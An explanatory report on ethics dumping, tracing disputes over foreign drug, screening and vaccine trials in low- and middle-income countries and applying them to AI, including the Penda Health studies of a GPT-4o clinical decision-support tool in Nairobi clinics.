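# Ethics Dumping in AI: Testing and Data Collection in Low- and Middle-Income Countries

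## What is ethics dumping, and what are research participants normally owed?

Ethics dumping is the practice of carrying out research in another country in ways that the researcher's own country would reject as unethical. Usually the sponsor, who pays for or directs the study, is in a rich country, and the participants live in a low- or middle-income country (an LMIC, in the World Bank's classification by national income). The participants' country is the host country. The term developed in medical research, and its best-known cases are drug trials and genetic studies. Since about 2019, writers on artificial intelligence have also applied it to testing election software on foreign voters, gathering personal data abroad to train algorithms, and many other practices.

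### Where the term comes from

The term "ethics dumping" comes from a European Commission funding call, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, which offered about €2 million for work on the problem under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The call defined ethics dumping as the export of "research practices that would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". Liao, Ma and Lei (2023), in *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, date the term to 2013. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Dumping*, date it to 2014 and record a fuller wording, since removed from the Commission's website, about European organisations working outside the EU "in a way that would not be accepted in Europe". The fuller wording is a little wider because it also covers research that would be acceptable in Europe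 but is carried out in an unacceptable way, such as a trial of an ordinary malaria drug run without telling the patients.

Both wordings require that someone exports a practice and that the exporter's own country would not accept it. A Kenyan company that tests an app on Kenyan patients without their knowledge wrongs them, but this is not ethics dumping because the company has not exported the practice.

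It is harder to establish whether a study would have been allowed at home, since this often means guessing what a committee would have said about a study it never saw. Liao and colleagues describe one case in which the home institution did refuse. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero wanted to join a living patient's head to a donor's body. His university in Turin dismissed him instead of approving the plan, and he took it to a partner in Harbin, where China's National Health Commission eventually stopped it. Few cases include a documented refusal, and the evidence is more often a law or guideline that would have ruled the study out.

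Schroeder and colleagues add a further test for the cases in their collection. Each had to involve a partner from a rich country that worked in an LMIC, used a practice its own country would prohibit or severely restrict, and caused harm or exploitation as a result. At least one case does not clearly meet this test. A US university genetically modified a banana to treat vitamin A deficiency in Uganda, ran feeding trials on students in the United States, and then abandoned the trials. Ugandans had reason to resent an uninvited intrusion into their food supply, when some local bananas already contained more of the nutrient, but it is hard to say which forbidden research practice anyone had exported.

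The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), is inconsistent about whether ethics dumping must be intentional. It borrows a definition in which researchers "intentionally" exploit weak oversight for gain, but lists cultural insensitivity and lack of due diligence among the causes and acknowledges that some researchers act unknowingly. Liao and colleagues include both researchers who are unprepared to work abroad and those escaping the rules at home. Times Higher Education's *Global efforts are required to eradicate ethics dumping* gives the example of a consent procedure that ignores local languages and levels of literacy, which may be due to carelessness alone. Carelessness and evasion can leave participants in the same position, which is a good reason to keep intent out of the definition. Intent still matters for blame and the remedy.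 Training may help a researcher who did not know the local language was a problem, but it will do little about a sponsor who chose the country for its weak rules.

### What participants are owed

The modern rules grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated to study how the disease progressed. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) traces the response through the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Belmont principles of 1978 to three values: respect for persons, beneficence (doing the most good and the least harm) and justice in who carries the risk. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets out the medical profession's own ethical principles for research on people, including research on their identifiable data or tissue. The association adopted the first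 version in 1964 to protect people from unethical experiments, according to its *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, and most countries have since put similar standards into law or regulation.

Informed consent is the best-known duty. According to WHO, the person must be competent to decide, must receive and understand the necessary information, and must choose free of coercion, undue influence or intimidation. A signature on a form that the signer cannot read does not meet the requirement of understanding. There are recognised exceptions, though. Under the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which writes international rules for health research, people may give broad consent, a single advance agreement to later research uses of their data. An ethics committee may also waive consent for stored data if the research would be impracticable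 otherwise, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. So the fact that nobody asked the participants does not by itself prove ethics dumping, because a committee in the researchers' home country might have granted the same waiver.

An independent ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve research on people before it starts. For international studies, article 23 of the Declaration calls for approval in both the sponsor's country and the host country. Often only the host committee can judge whether a study makes sense locally, but Schroeder and colleagues report that chairs of Kenyan committees have described foreign researchers who declared local approval unnecessary because a committee at home had already approved the study.

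WHO describes a case that shows how an ethics committee reviews an AI project. Researchers wanted voice recordings from 25 adolescents in treatment for depression and related disorders, so that a company could look for signs of illness in their speech. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who could use the recordings and for how long, whether the trained algorithm might retain data that could indirectly identify the teenagers, and whether the company could do as it liked with the results. WHO suggests other questions the committee could have asked, including whether 25 people were enough and what safeguards applied to consent from minors in psychiatric care.

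Participants are also owed a fair balance of risk and benefit. The expected benefits to them or to others must justify the risks, and WHO wants ethics committees to ask whether the population that bears the risk is likely to benefit, including through affordable access to whatever the research produces. Schroeder and colleagues describe a case where this balance was unfair. In 1995 a US university team collected blood from tens of thousands of poor Chinese villagers, who each got a free meal and at most three dollars. A US drug company that had helped fund the project claimed the relevant patents and drew multimillion-dollar investment.

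Finally, some people, such as children, the very poor, and patients who depend on the clinic recruiting them, need extra protection because they are easier to wrong. Someone who believes that treatment depends on signing cannot freely refuse. On the established view, research with vulnerable groups is justifiable only if it addresses a need of their own, and Schroeder and colleagues add that outsiders cannot identify that need without asking them.

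### How the term reached AI

In 2019, the philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the idea of ethics dumping to digital technology. In his version, a company exports a practice that would be considered unethical at home, then imports the resulting product. A European firm might train face recognition on personal data collected under weak foreign privacy law, then sell the finished algorithm in Europe, where collecting the data that way would have been illegal. The import matters because a buyer cannot tell from a finished algorithm how the data behind it was obtained. *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) builds on Floridi and argues that strict EU rules may themselves push developers of medical AI to gather health data in LMICs. The paper acknowledges that secrecy about training data and commercial agreements makes the full scope hard to trace,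 so its argument currently relies more on incentives than on a count of incidents.

In 2020 Mohamed and colleagues applied the term to beta-testing, which means trying early versions of software on real users to find faults. They argued that some organisations choose to test abroad specifically because safeguards are missing there or because the test would be illegal at home. Their main example is the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica's election work in Kenya and Nigeria. Applying the term to beta-testing broadens it, since few people who run beta-tests think of them as research. The paper also cites a New Zealand child-welfare algorithm aimed first at Māori, and predictive policing software that the US firm Palantir tried out in New Orleans without public approval. Both may be exploitative, but they are not ethics dumping in the Commission's sense, because a government and a company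 were experimenting on people in their own countries.

*Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* (Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, 2024) uses the term much more broadly, for any unfair shifting of ethical burdens from developers, guideline writers, institutions and regulators onto users and communities poorly equipped to handle them. One of its examples is OpenAI's decision not to watermark ChatGPT's text, which left other people to work out what a machine had written. Another is AuroraAI, a Finnish government programme to guide citizens through public services, which got an ethics board after much of the work was done.

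These may be fair complaints, but AuroraAI was a Finnish system for people in Finland, and nobody moved it from a country with strict rules to one with lax rules. If "ethics dumping" includes cases like this, it applies to almost any product whose maker leaves hard questions to the buyer, and it no longer distinguishes the company that tests on patients in Nairobi what it could not test on patients in London. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor concede that some transfers of responsibility are necessary and that it is hard to tell these from unfair ones. Much of what they describe fits Floridi's separate term "ethics shirking", which means doing less ethical work where it seems to bring less return. The rest of this report uses "ethics dumping" in the narrow sense, to mean carrying out research practices in another country that the researcher's own country would not ethically accept. Software tests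 and data collection can qualify as readily as drug trials, with or without bad intent.

### Data colonialism

The related idea of data colonialism describes companies or researchers, mostly from rich countries, who take data from people in poorer ones with little regard for their consent or interests and keep the resulting value, much as colonial powers took land and labour. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues see the groundwork for it in services such as Free Basics, which Facebook launched in more than twenty African countries in 2016 to give free access to a list of websites. They argue that Africans give up their personal data in exchange for free internet services. Data colonialism concerns who ends up with the control and the money, while ethics dumping concerns a difference between two countries' standards. If a company tracked Nigerians' browsing exactly as it tracks Americans', a critic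 might reasonably call that colonial, even though it would not be ethics dumping. Mohamed and colleagues, who favour the colonial comparison, warn that it can reduce real lives to a contest between the powerful and the oppressed. Leaving people out of the data can also harm them. WHO notes that genomic data sets consist largely of data from white Europeans, and tools built on such data may serve everyone else badly.

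### Why AI fits the rules badly

The duties owed to participants apply only once someone has decided that a project is research on people. The ethics committee at WHO's headquarters counts a project as this kind of research if it systematically collects or analyses data to produce new knowledge, and if people either undergo an intervention, observation or contact or become individually identifiable. Much AI work falls outside definitions like this one.

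One way to avoid ethics review is to describe a study as something other than research. A company that watches how users respond to an experimental chatbot can call this product development. A hospital that switches on a new tool can call it deployment, or a quality improvement study, meaning an evaluation of changes to its own service. WHO reports that companies may never submit such work for review, and that ethics committees may decide product improvement is outside their remit. How the work is classified matters more for AI than for drugs, because AI can go from published research to commercial product in as little as twelve months. WHO describes a US supplier of electronic health records that built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quickly released it to hospitals. Independent researchers, whose findings the company disputes, later found that the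 model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for nearly one in five of all hospital patients.

The other way to avoid these obligations is to have no contact with participants. Developers can train a model on stored records without meeting patients, and US federal rules on human research do not cover studies of de-identified health records. Removing names protects patients less than it seems to. In New Zealand, a researcher working with committee approval de-identified a set of chest X-rays and shared it worldwide. A later project showed that individual X-rays could be matched across images, so anyone who held identifiable scans of the same patients could have restored the names. A request to take the data down followed.

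Partners can also divide a project so that neither half gets a full review. In a study that did not involve AI, Facebook altered users' news feeds to test whether this changed their moods, and reviewed the study only internally. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the results, decided that their work did not need its review because they were analysing existing data.

All of these cases happened in rich countries, which complicates the comparison between standards at home and abroad. When the AI company DeepMind received identifiable patient records from Britain's National Health Service without explicit consent, no ethics committee had approved the project either. If a British firm now did the same with Kenyan records, a critic who called it ethics dumping would have to show that British practice has since tightened, or argue that the home standard is what British people accept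 on reflection, not what their regulators miss. The Commission's phrase "on ethical grounds" favours the second reading, but that reading makes the charge harder to prove, because what a country accepts on reflection cannot be looked up like a statute.

AI projects can put people in host countries at risk through testing, data collection and data work. In testing, a tool that may not work is used on real patients, voters or benefit claimants, and a company that runs the test online may have no local partner whose committee would review the plan. In data collection, the people whose faces or records trained a tool may never get access to it. Data work is the paid labelling of data, rating of model outputs and reviewing of harmful content, much of it done in countries with weak labour laws. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that it provides income and flexible hours, but object to the very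 low pay and the little attention given to working conditions. It is unsettled whether data workers count as research participants. WHO advises researchers not to assume that a project using data workers needs no ethical oversight, and to check the labour practices of the firms that supply them regardless.

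## What happened when drug trials moved to poorer countries?

In the 1990s, well before anyone asked the same question about software, doctors were arguing about whether a sponsor may run a trial abroad that it could not run at home. The best-known dispute concerned a drug that stops pregnant women with HIV from infecting their babies. It was about the standard of care, meaning the treatment owed to participants who do not get the new intervention.

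### AZT and the standard of care

In 1994 researchers in the United States and France showed that zidovudine, an HIV drug usually called AZT, prevents most infections from mother to child. Treated women in their trial, ACTG 076, took it by mouth from as early as the fourteenth week of pregnancy and by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. About 8% of these babies became infected, against about 25% in the placebo group. The US Public Health Service recommended the treatment within months.

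Most pregnant women with HIV lived in countries where they could not get the full course of zidovudine, which reduces the risk of passing the virus to the baby. The drug cost about $800 per pregnancy, many women first saw a midwife late in pregnancy, and few clinics could give it intravenously. Most mothers also breastfed, which can pass on the virus after birth. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether a shorter, cheaper course would work, and most of the new trials compared it with a placebo.

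Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the US consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission of the Human Immunodeficiency Virus in Developing Countries* (1997). They counted 16 trials in developing countries, and in 15 of them some or all of the women got no antiretroviral drugs. US agencies funded nine of the 15. In two comparable trials inside the United States, every woman had access to the drugs. Lurie and Wolfe thought that, since AZT worked, researchers should have tested whether a short course worked about as well as the long one, which they could do by giving every woman one or the other. Harvard researchers were already doing this in Thailand.

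Marcia Angell, then executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, took their side in an editorial. She held that control groups in any country should receive the best current treatment, not the best local one. Otherwise, she argued, a country's poverty becomes a reason to run studies there that nobody could run elsewhere. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose defenders had also argued that the men would not have been treated anyway.

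Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two US agencies involved, replied in *Ethical Complexities of Conducting Research in Developing Countries* (1997). They wrote that in Malawi, the drugs in the long course for one mother and baby cost more than 600 times what the country spent on health care per person each year. So no Malawian woman lost the long course by joining a trial. They also argued that health ministries needed trials with a placebo group. If a trial compared only the two courses, and 15% of babies became infected after the short one and 8% after the long one, a government that could never buy the long course would learn that the short one was worse, but not whether it was better than nothing. Varmus and Satcher also quoted the chair of a Ugandan research committee, who objected to outsiders treating the Ugandan trial as an American one.

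Lurie and Wolfe answered that researchers could take the untreated infection rate from earlier records. The Thai short-course trial, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran in Bangkok with the Thai health ministry, gives some reason to doubt this. The 397 women took AZT or a placebo from the 36th week of pregnancy through labour, and all of them fed their babies formula. Shaffer and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 1999 that 9.4% of babies in the AZT group became infected, against 18.9% in the placebo group. The untreated rate in Bangkok had been about 24% a few years earlier. Researchers who relied on that figure would have concluded that the short course prevented about 60% of infections, rather than about 50%.

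When the result came out in February 1998, the sponsors stopped giving placebos in the other trials. The result showed that a short course, at roughly $50, worked better than a placebo when mothers did not breastfeed. It did not show how much of the protection would survive breastfeeding, or how the short course compared with a longer one. Trials in West Africa later showed that much of the protection was lost with breastfeeding. After two years, about 22% of the children in the AZT groups had HIV, against 30% in the placebo groups. In 2000 the Harvard team answered the second question with a trial of 1,437 women and no placebo. An early check found infection rates of 10.5% with the shortest regimen and 4.1% with the longest, and the team dropped the shortest.

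Both designs therefore produced useful results in the same country. This weakens the claim that Thailand needed a placebo trial, though the case for one was stronger in Malawi, where the long course was harder to provide. The placebo design also left more babies infected. In Bangkok, 37 babies in the placebo group became infected, compared with 18 in the AZT group.

Whether the trials were ethics dumping depends on how the practice is described. If it was giving a placebo when a proven treatment existed, US agencies sponsored abroad what the United States would not have allowed at home. If it was comparing a new treatment with the care people could actually get, an American committee would have accepted that too, though American women had better care to compare with. Both descriptions are fair. A better test is probably whether the host country itself needed the research question answered.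 Thailand built a national programme around short-course AZT by 2000, which supports the trials' defenders.

The defence that the alternative was unaffordable does not apply to every placebo trial abroad. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues report that AstraZeneca's placebo trials of the antipsychotic Seroquel, in patients with schizophrenia or acute mania, took place almost exclusively in LMICs because EU and US law was strict. Cheap older antipsychotics already existed in those countries.

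### Pfizer's Trovan trial in Kano

In 1996 a meningitis epidemic killed more than 10,000 people in Nigeria. The US drug company Pfizer flew a team to the infectious diseases hospital in Kano, where it gave 100 children its new antibiotic Trovan and another 100 children ceftriaxone, an established treatment. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Others survived with deafness, paralysis or brain damage, which meningitis itself often causes.

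The deaths do not suggest that Trovan was the worse drug, and the dispute over the AZT trials is barely relevant because the control group received a proven drug. The accusations concerned consent and honesty. Families said Pfizer never told them that the drug was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was treating children with a proven drug for free at the same hospital. They also accused Pfizer of cutting the dose of ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better by comparison. Pfizer replied that the dose was sufficient and that parents, many of whom could not read, had agreed orally.

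Pfizer also had a letter saying that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial. In January 2001 the *Washington Post* reported that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time, and that the trial's local leader, a Nigerian doctor, admitted that his office had written the letter about a year after the trial.

The lawsuits took more than a decade, and no court ever ruled on what the parents had been told. In 2009 a US federal appeals court ruled that the families could sue in the United States, because international law forbids medical experiments without consent. That July Pfizer settled with Kano State for $75 million without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $35 million was for participants, $30 million for health projects and $10 million for legal costs. The first four families received $175,000 each in 2011, fifteen years after the trial.

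If the families' account is right, this trial is the clearest case of ethics dumping in the section. An American hospital could not lawfully have run it without both an ethics committee's approval and parents' informed consent. Children in Kano also had little to gain from the drug. US regulators approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but never for children, and restricted it in 1999 after reports of liver failure.

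### Cervical screening in India

Cervical cancer develops slowly, and screening can catch it before it becomes dangerous. From the late 1990s, researchers ran three large trials in India to find a cheaper method than the Pap smear, which needs a laboratory. According to Van Kolfschooten and colleagues, the organizations behind this work were the International Agency for Research on Cancer (part of WHO), the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation.

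The trials in Mumbai, Osmanabad and Dindigul covered 363,553 women. Of these, 138,624 were in control arms that received no screening, and 254 of them died of cervical cancer. Screening would have saved only some of them. In Mumbai, health workers dabbed vinegar on the cervix and looked for patches that turned white. This cut cervical cancer deaths by 31%, with 67 in the screened group and 98 in a control arm of about the same size.

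Eric Suba, an American pathologist, complained to the US government that the trials had left women unscreened to measure a death rate when a proven method existed. His complaint closely resembles Lurie and Wolfe's. The researchers answered that India had no national screening programme, so the control arm received the usual care there, plus some health education. They could also point to the results from Osmanabad, in rural Maharashtra. One round of testing there for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes the disease, roughly halved deaths, but one round of Pap smears produced no clear reduction. Pap smears had been proven in rich countries, where women had repeat visits and laboratories were good.

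This reply is fair on the Pap smear but weaker on consent, which does not depend on what a country can afford. In 2012 the US office that oversees research on people found that the Mumbai researchers had not told women enough about their alternatives. A woman who knew she could pay for a test elsewhere might have done so.

India later adopted the vinegar method. Its 2016 guidelines call for screening women every five years from age 30, but a national survey in 2019–21 found that fewer than 2% of women aged 30 to 49 had ever been screened. The trials answered a question that mattered to India, but very few Indian women have benefited so far.

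### Hepatitis B vaccine in Guinea-Bissau

The argument resumed in December 2025, when the CDC awarded $1.6 million to the University of Southern Denmark for a trial by its Bandim Health Project, which has done research in Guinea-Bissau since 1978. WHO recommends a hepatitis B vaccine at birth because about 90% of babies who catch the virus during childbirth carry it for life, with a high risk of cirrhosis and liver cancer. Guinea-Bissau gives the first dose at six weeks and had planned to introduce a birth dose by 2028.

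The January 2026 protocol called for at least 14,500 newborns, according to EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026). All would get the tuberculosis and polio vaccines at birth, and half would also get the hepatitis B vaccine. The researchers accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B. They wanted to count deaths from any cause and hospital admissions for infection in the first 42 days because earlier studies in The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau had raised questions about a possible link between the vaccine and higher mortality, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026).

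The researchers likened the dispute to the HIV debates of the 1990s. In Bandim Health Project's *Ethical questions about the planned hepatitis B birth dose trial in Guinea-Bissau*, they argue that no child would get fewer vaccines than national policy provides, and that half would get one more. They also say there was equipoise, meaning honest disagreement among experts about which option is better, over the vaccine's overall effect on health. As evidence they cite their critics, some of whom said the trial deprived babies of a vital vaccine while others said it exposed them to a harmful one. This is a poor argument, because critics can contradict each other even when the evidence favors one side.

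WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* found no credible safety signal that would justify the risk, and held that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical". It added that the lack of a placebo in the control arm invited bias. The current Declaration of Helsinki allows a control arm without the best proven treatment only if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm, and lifelong hepatitis B is such a harm.

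The AZT defence also fits this trial badly. Varmus and Satcher could argue that the long course of AZT was out of reach, but here the proven treatment was a single cheap injection. The team was ready to give it to half the babies, and the government had already decided to adopt it.

Denmark does not vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B, so the comparison with Denmark is less simple than some critics implied. The United States also dropped its advice to vaccinate every newborn in December 2025. But Denmark tests pregnant women and vaccinates the babies of infected mothers at birth. The trial's first protocol did not include testing mothers, so it would have left the babies of infected mothers unprotected, and a Danish committee would almost certainly refuse a trial that did that. The researchers said they left out testing because it would create duties to infected mothers that nobody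 could be sure of meeting.

Bandim Health Project changed its plan in the August version of its *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026), which adds a placebo and tests mothers for hepatitis B and HIV. If every exposed baby then got the vaccine, the trial would come close to Danish practice. But WHO estimates that more than 12% of adults in Guinea-Bissau carry hepatitis B, so unvaccinated babies there would still be more likely than Danish ones to catch it from someone else in the household.

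Guinea-Bissau's national ethics committee approved the trial's first protocol in November 2025, but the health minister said the committee's six members had never met, according to Africanews' *US-backed hepatitis B vaccine study halted in Guinea-Bissau* (2026). The government suspended the trial in January, while US health officials insisted it would go ahead. Magda Robalo, a former health minister, objected to researchers using her people for what "you cannot do in the Global North", according to IBTimes UK's *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'* (2026).

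The committee approved the revised protocol in July, as did the Danish university on 7 October. CIDRAP's *Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university* reports that the dean who approved it said the government of Guinea-Bissau still had to authorise the study. The government never did so, and on 19 October police searched the project's offices and seized vaccines. Within days a lead researcher announced that the trial would not proceed. The government stopped the trial after ethics committees in both countries had accepted the revised design. WHO's representative in the country says officials may now introduce the birth dose in early 2027, about a year ahead of schedule.

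### What to look for in AI cases

An AI trial also has a comparator, though it is easier to overlook than a placebo. If a clinic has no radiologist, researchers can compare their software with having no one read the scans, and the software may look impressive even if it does worse than any radiologist in the sponsor's country. That could be a fair test for a health ministry deciding whether to buy the software. It is much harder to defend if the company chose the comparison to collect evidence for sales in Europe, or if researchers could have consulted a radiologist by phone but did not.

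The parents in Kano knew that their children were getting treatment, but complained that they did not know it was an experiment. A patient whose nurse consults an AI tool may likewise have agreed only to an appointment. Whether the patient gave meaningful consent depends partly on what they heard about the tool and whether refusing it meant going without care.

When a study ends, a drug company leaves with results, but an AI developer may also leave with the patients' records and a model trained on them. The developer can continue selling that model whether or not the clinic keeps the tool.

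## How have medical AI tools been tested on patients in Africa?

The best-documented African tests of a large language model in ordinary medical care took place in Nairobi in 2025, at the clinics of Penda Health, a Kenyan social enterprise. Penda's 16 clinics receive more than a thousand patient visits a day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya.

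### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, a model from the US company OpenAI, to look for mistakes in what the clinician has typed. In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, the clinician had to press a button to get feedback. The January 2025 version runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

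A green tick means that the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can click on or ignore. Red means a safety problem, such as missing vital signs, and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though they can still keep their original decision. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old with a fever and a blocked nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert pointed to his heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

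Before Penda switched on the background version, its quality team reviewed 100 cases from the button version and rated none of the advice as unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger review with less reassuring results. A panel of Kenyan doctors read 1,469 records from mid-2024 and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), which clinicians had followed at least partly in 67 cases. Clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Follow-up records showed no patient who came to harm as a result, and many of the faults were omissions, where the model did not correct the clinician's mistake. But Penda advertised for the doctors on this panel on 30 January 2025, the day the background version went live, so their findings came too late to influence the launch.

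### The rollout study and the general consent form

Penda randomly chose half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics to get a new version of an AI decision-support tool, and left the other half without it until 18 April. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups. It reports 39,849 visits in total, but the groups it describes add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors worked there.

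OpenAI also recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to AI Consult, those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. By these figures, the graders found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. However, when two graders read the same record, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

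Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients.

Korom and colleagues call their work a quality improvement study, but it still went through ethics review. The ethics committee of AMREF Health Africa, a health charity based in Nairobi, approved it, as did the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County. The committee accepted Penda's general consent form instead of requiring consent specific to the study. In that form, patients agree in advance that researchers may use their data without their names and that Penda may phone them afterwards. The committee reasoned that patients would get the same care during the rollout whether or not anyone studied it, that Penda collected all the data routinely,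 and that the researchers would see no names.

The argument about data is sound and matches the usual grounds for waiving consent to research on stored records. The argument about care is weaker, because the committee's file number dates from 2024, which suggests that Penda and OpenAI planned the study before the first clinician got the new version.

A bigger difficulty is that the consent form covered patients' data and not the tool. Patients signed nothing about the new tool, which used GPT-4o and might change their treatment. In 11,664 of the 52,409 eligible visits, patients had not agreed to the form. The researchers left these visits out of the analysis, but the lack of consent did not affect whether the clinician had the tool. Penda did ask its clinicians for written consent to an anonymous survey about the software, because such surveys were not part of their normal work.

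The best defence is that clinics change their software all the time without asking patients. Few doctors tell patients when a machine has read their electrocardiogram, and *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) discusses whether AI should be treated differently. If Penda had given AI Consult to every clinician on the same day and measured nothing, hardly anyone would have expected it to ask patients for written consent. Requiring consent only when clinics check whether their tools work would discourage them from checking.

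This defence works best for a clinic deciding whether to keep its own software, and less well when the model's maker pays for the study and can use the result to promote its product. OpenAI's interest in this market extends beyond Penda. It has since joined the Gates Foundation in Horizon 1000, a programme to bring AI to African clinics. Patients might reasonably want to know about that interest, even if they would have agreed anyway.

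### Alerts that the clinicians never saw

AI Consult also checked the visits of clinicians who did not have it, which Penda called shadow mode. GPT-4o graded the notes green, yellow or red as usual, but the system stored the grades without showing them to the clinician.

Developers often run a medical tool silently before anyone relies on it. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting blocked kidneys in infants that did well in development but no better than chance on new patients. Its developers found the causes and fixed them before any child's care depended on it. At Penda, however, the silent version ran at the same time as the live one in the same clinics, which let the researchers compare the two. By the end of the study, about 20% of the AI group's visits finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% of the control group's.

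Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five of them about control patients. Korom and colleagues concluded that in three of those five cases, GPT-4o's hidden red alerts might have prevented the mistake if the clinician had seen and followed them. One clinician missed a case of anaemia, and another wrote an unsafe prescription for a newborn. In the third case, a young adult came in with chest pain and a racing heart, and later died. GPT-4o had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

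A baby in the AI group also died, after arriving with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen that early in the rollout. The news site iAfrica reported that clinicians ignored the alerts in one of the two deaths, but Korom and colleagues do not know whether the baby's clinician saw them.

The argument that Penda had a duty to warn the clinician treating the patient with chest pain starts from Penda's own trust in the alerts. Penda trusted them enough to interrupt other clinicians in the same building, and it reserved red for problems that a clinician must not miss. Researchers who happen to see a tumour on a volunteer's scan are normally expected to tell someone, and this alert concerned a patient who was still in the clinic.

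There are two good replies. First, nobody was reading the alerts as they came in, and anyone who had been would have struggled to pick out this one. Two in five control visits ended with a red alert, and many of those alerts were not worth acting on. The graders found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final alert on the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. Second, shadow mode did not make the patient worse off, so it would be perverse to blame Penda for keeping a record. If Penda had switched the software off for the control group, the clinician would have known exactly as much, and nobody would have learned about the missed warning.

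The second reply seems right, but it leaves open whether half of the clinicians should have gone without the tool. This was defensible in January 2025, because nobody had shown that the new version helped patients, and the previous version had sometimes given harmful advice. It is less clear why those clinicians had to go without every alert. Penda could have shown all clinicians the alerts for a few emergencies, such as chest pain with a fast heart rate or dangerously low oxygen, and hidden only the other alerts from the control group. The study would have lost very little, since such cases are rare and it measured errors across thousands of ordinary visits.

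Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run them. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that running a tool silently complicates informed consent and equipoise.

### The trial with written consent

On 22 April, four days after the rollout study ended, a stricter trial of the same tool, AI Consult, began at all 16 Penda clinics. The Seattle-based health charity PATH sponsored it and the Gates Foundation paid for it. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work with it disabled, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

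Before the consultation, research assistants told patients that clinicians would have help from AI software and asked for written consent. Parents or guardians signed for children, and children aged 12 or over also had to agree. An independent safety board reviewed the trial, including after the first 1,000 patients. Only 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined, which weakens the argument that asking patients in the rollout study would have been impractical. The same ethics committee had approved both studies, and the clinics were nearly all the same. However, asking for consent required a team of research assistants, and the trial had about a quarter as many patients as the rollout study.

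The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures.

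The figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. The rollout study split clinicians evenly within each clinic, but this trial seems not to have. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. Failure rates can differ greatly between clinics, for instance because some see sicker patients.

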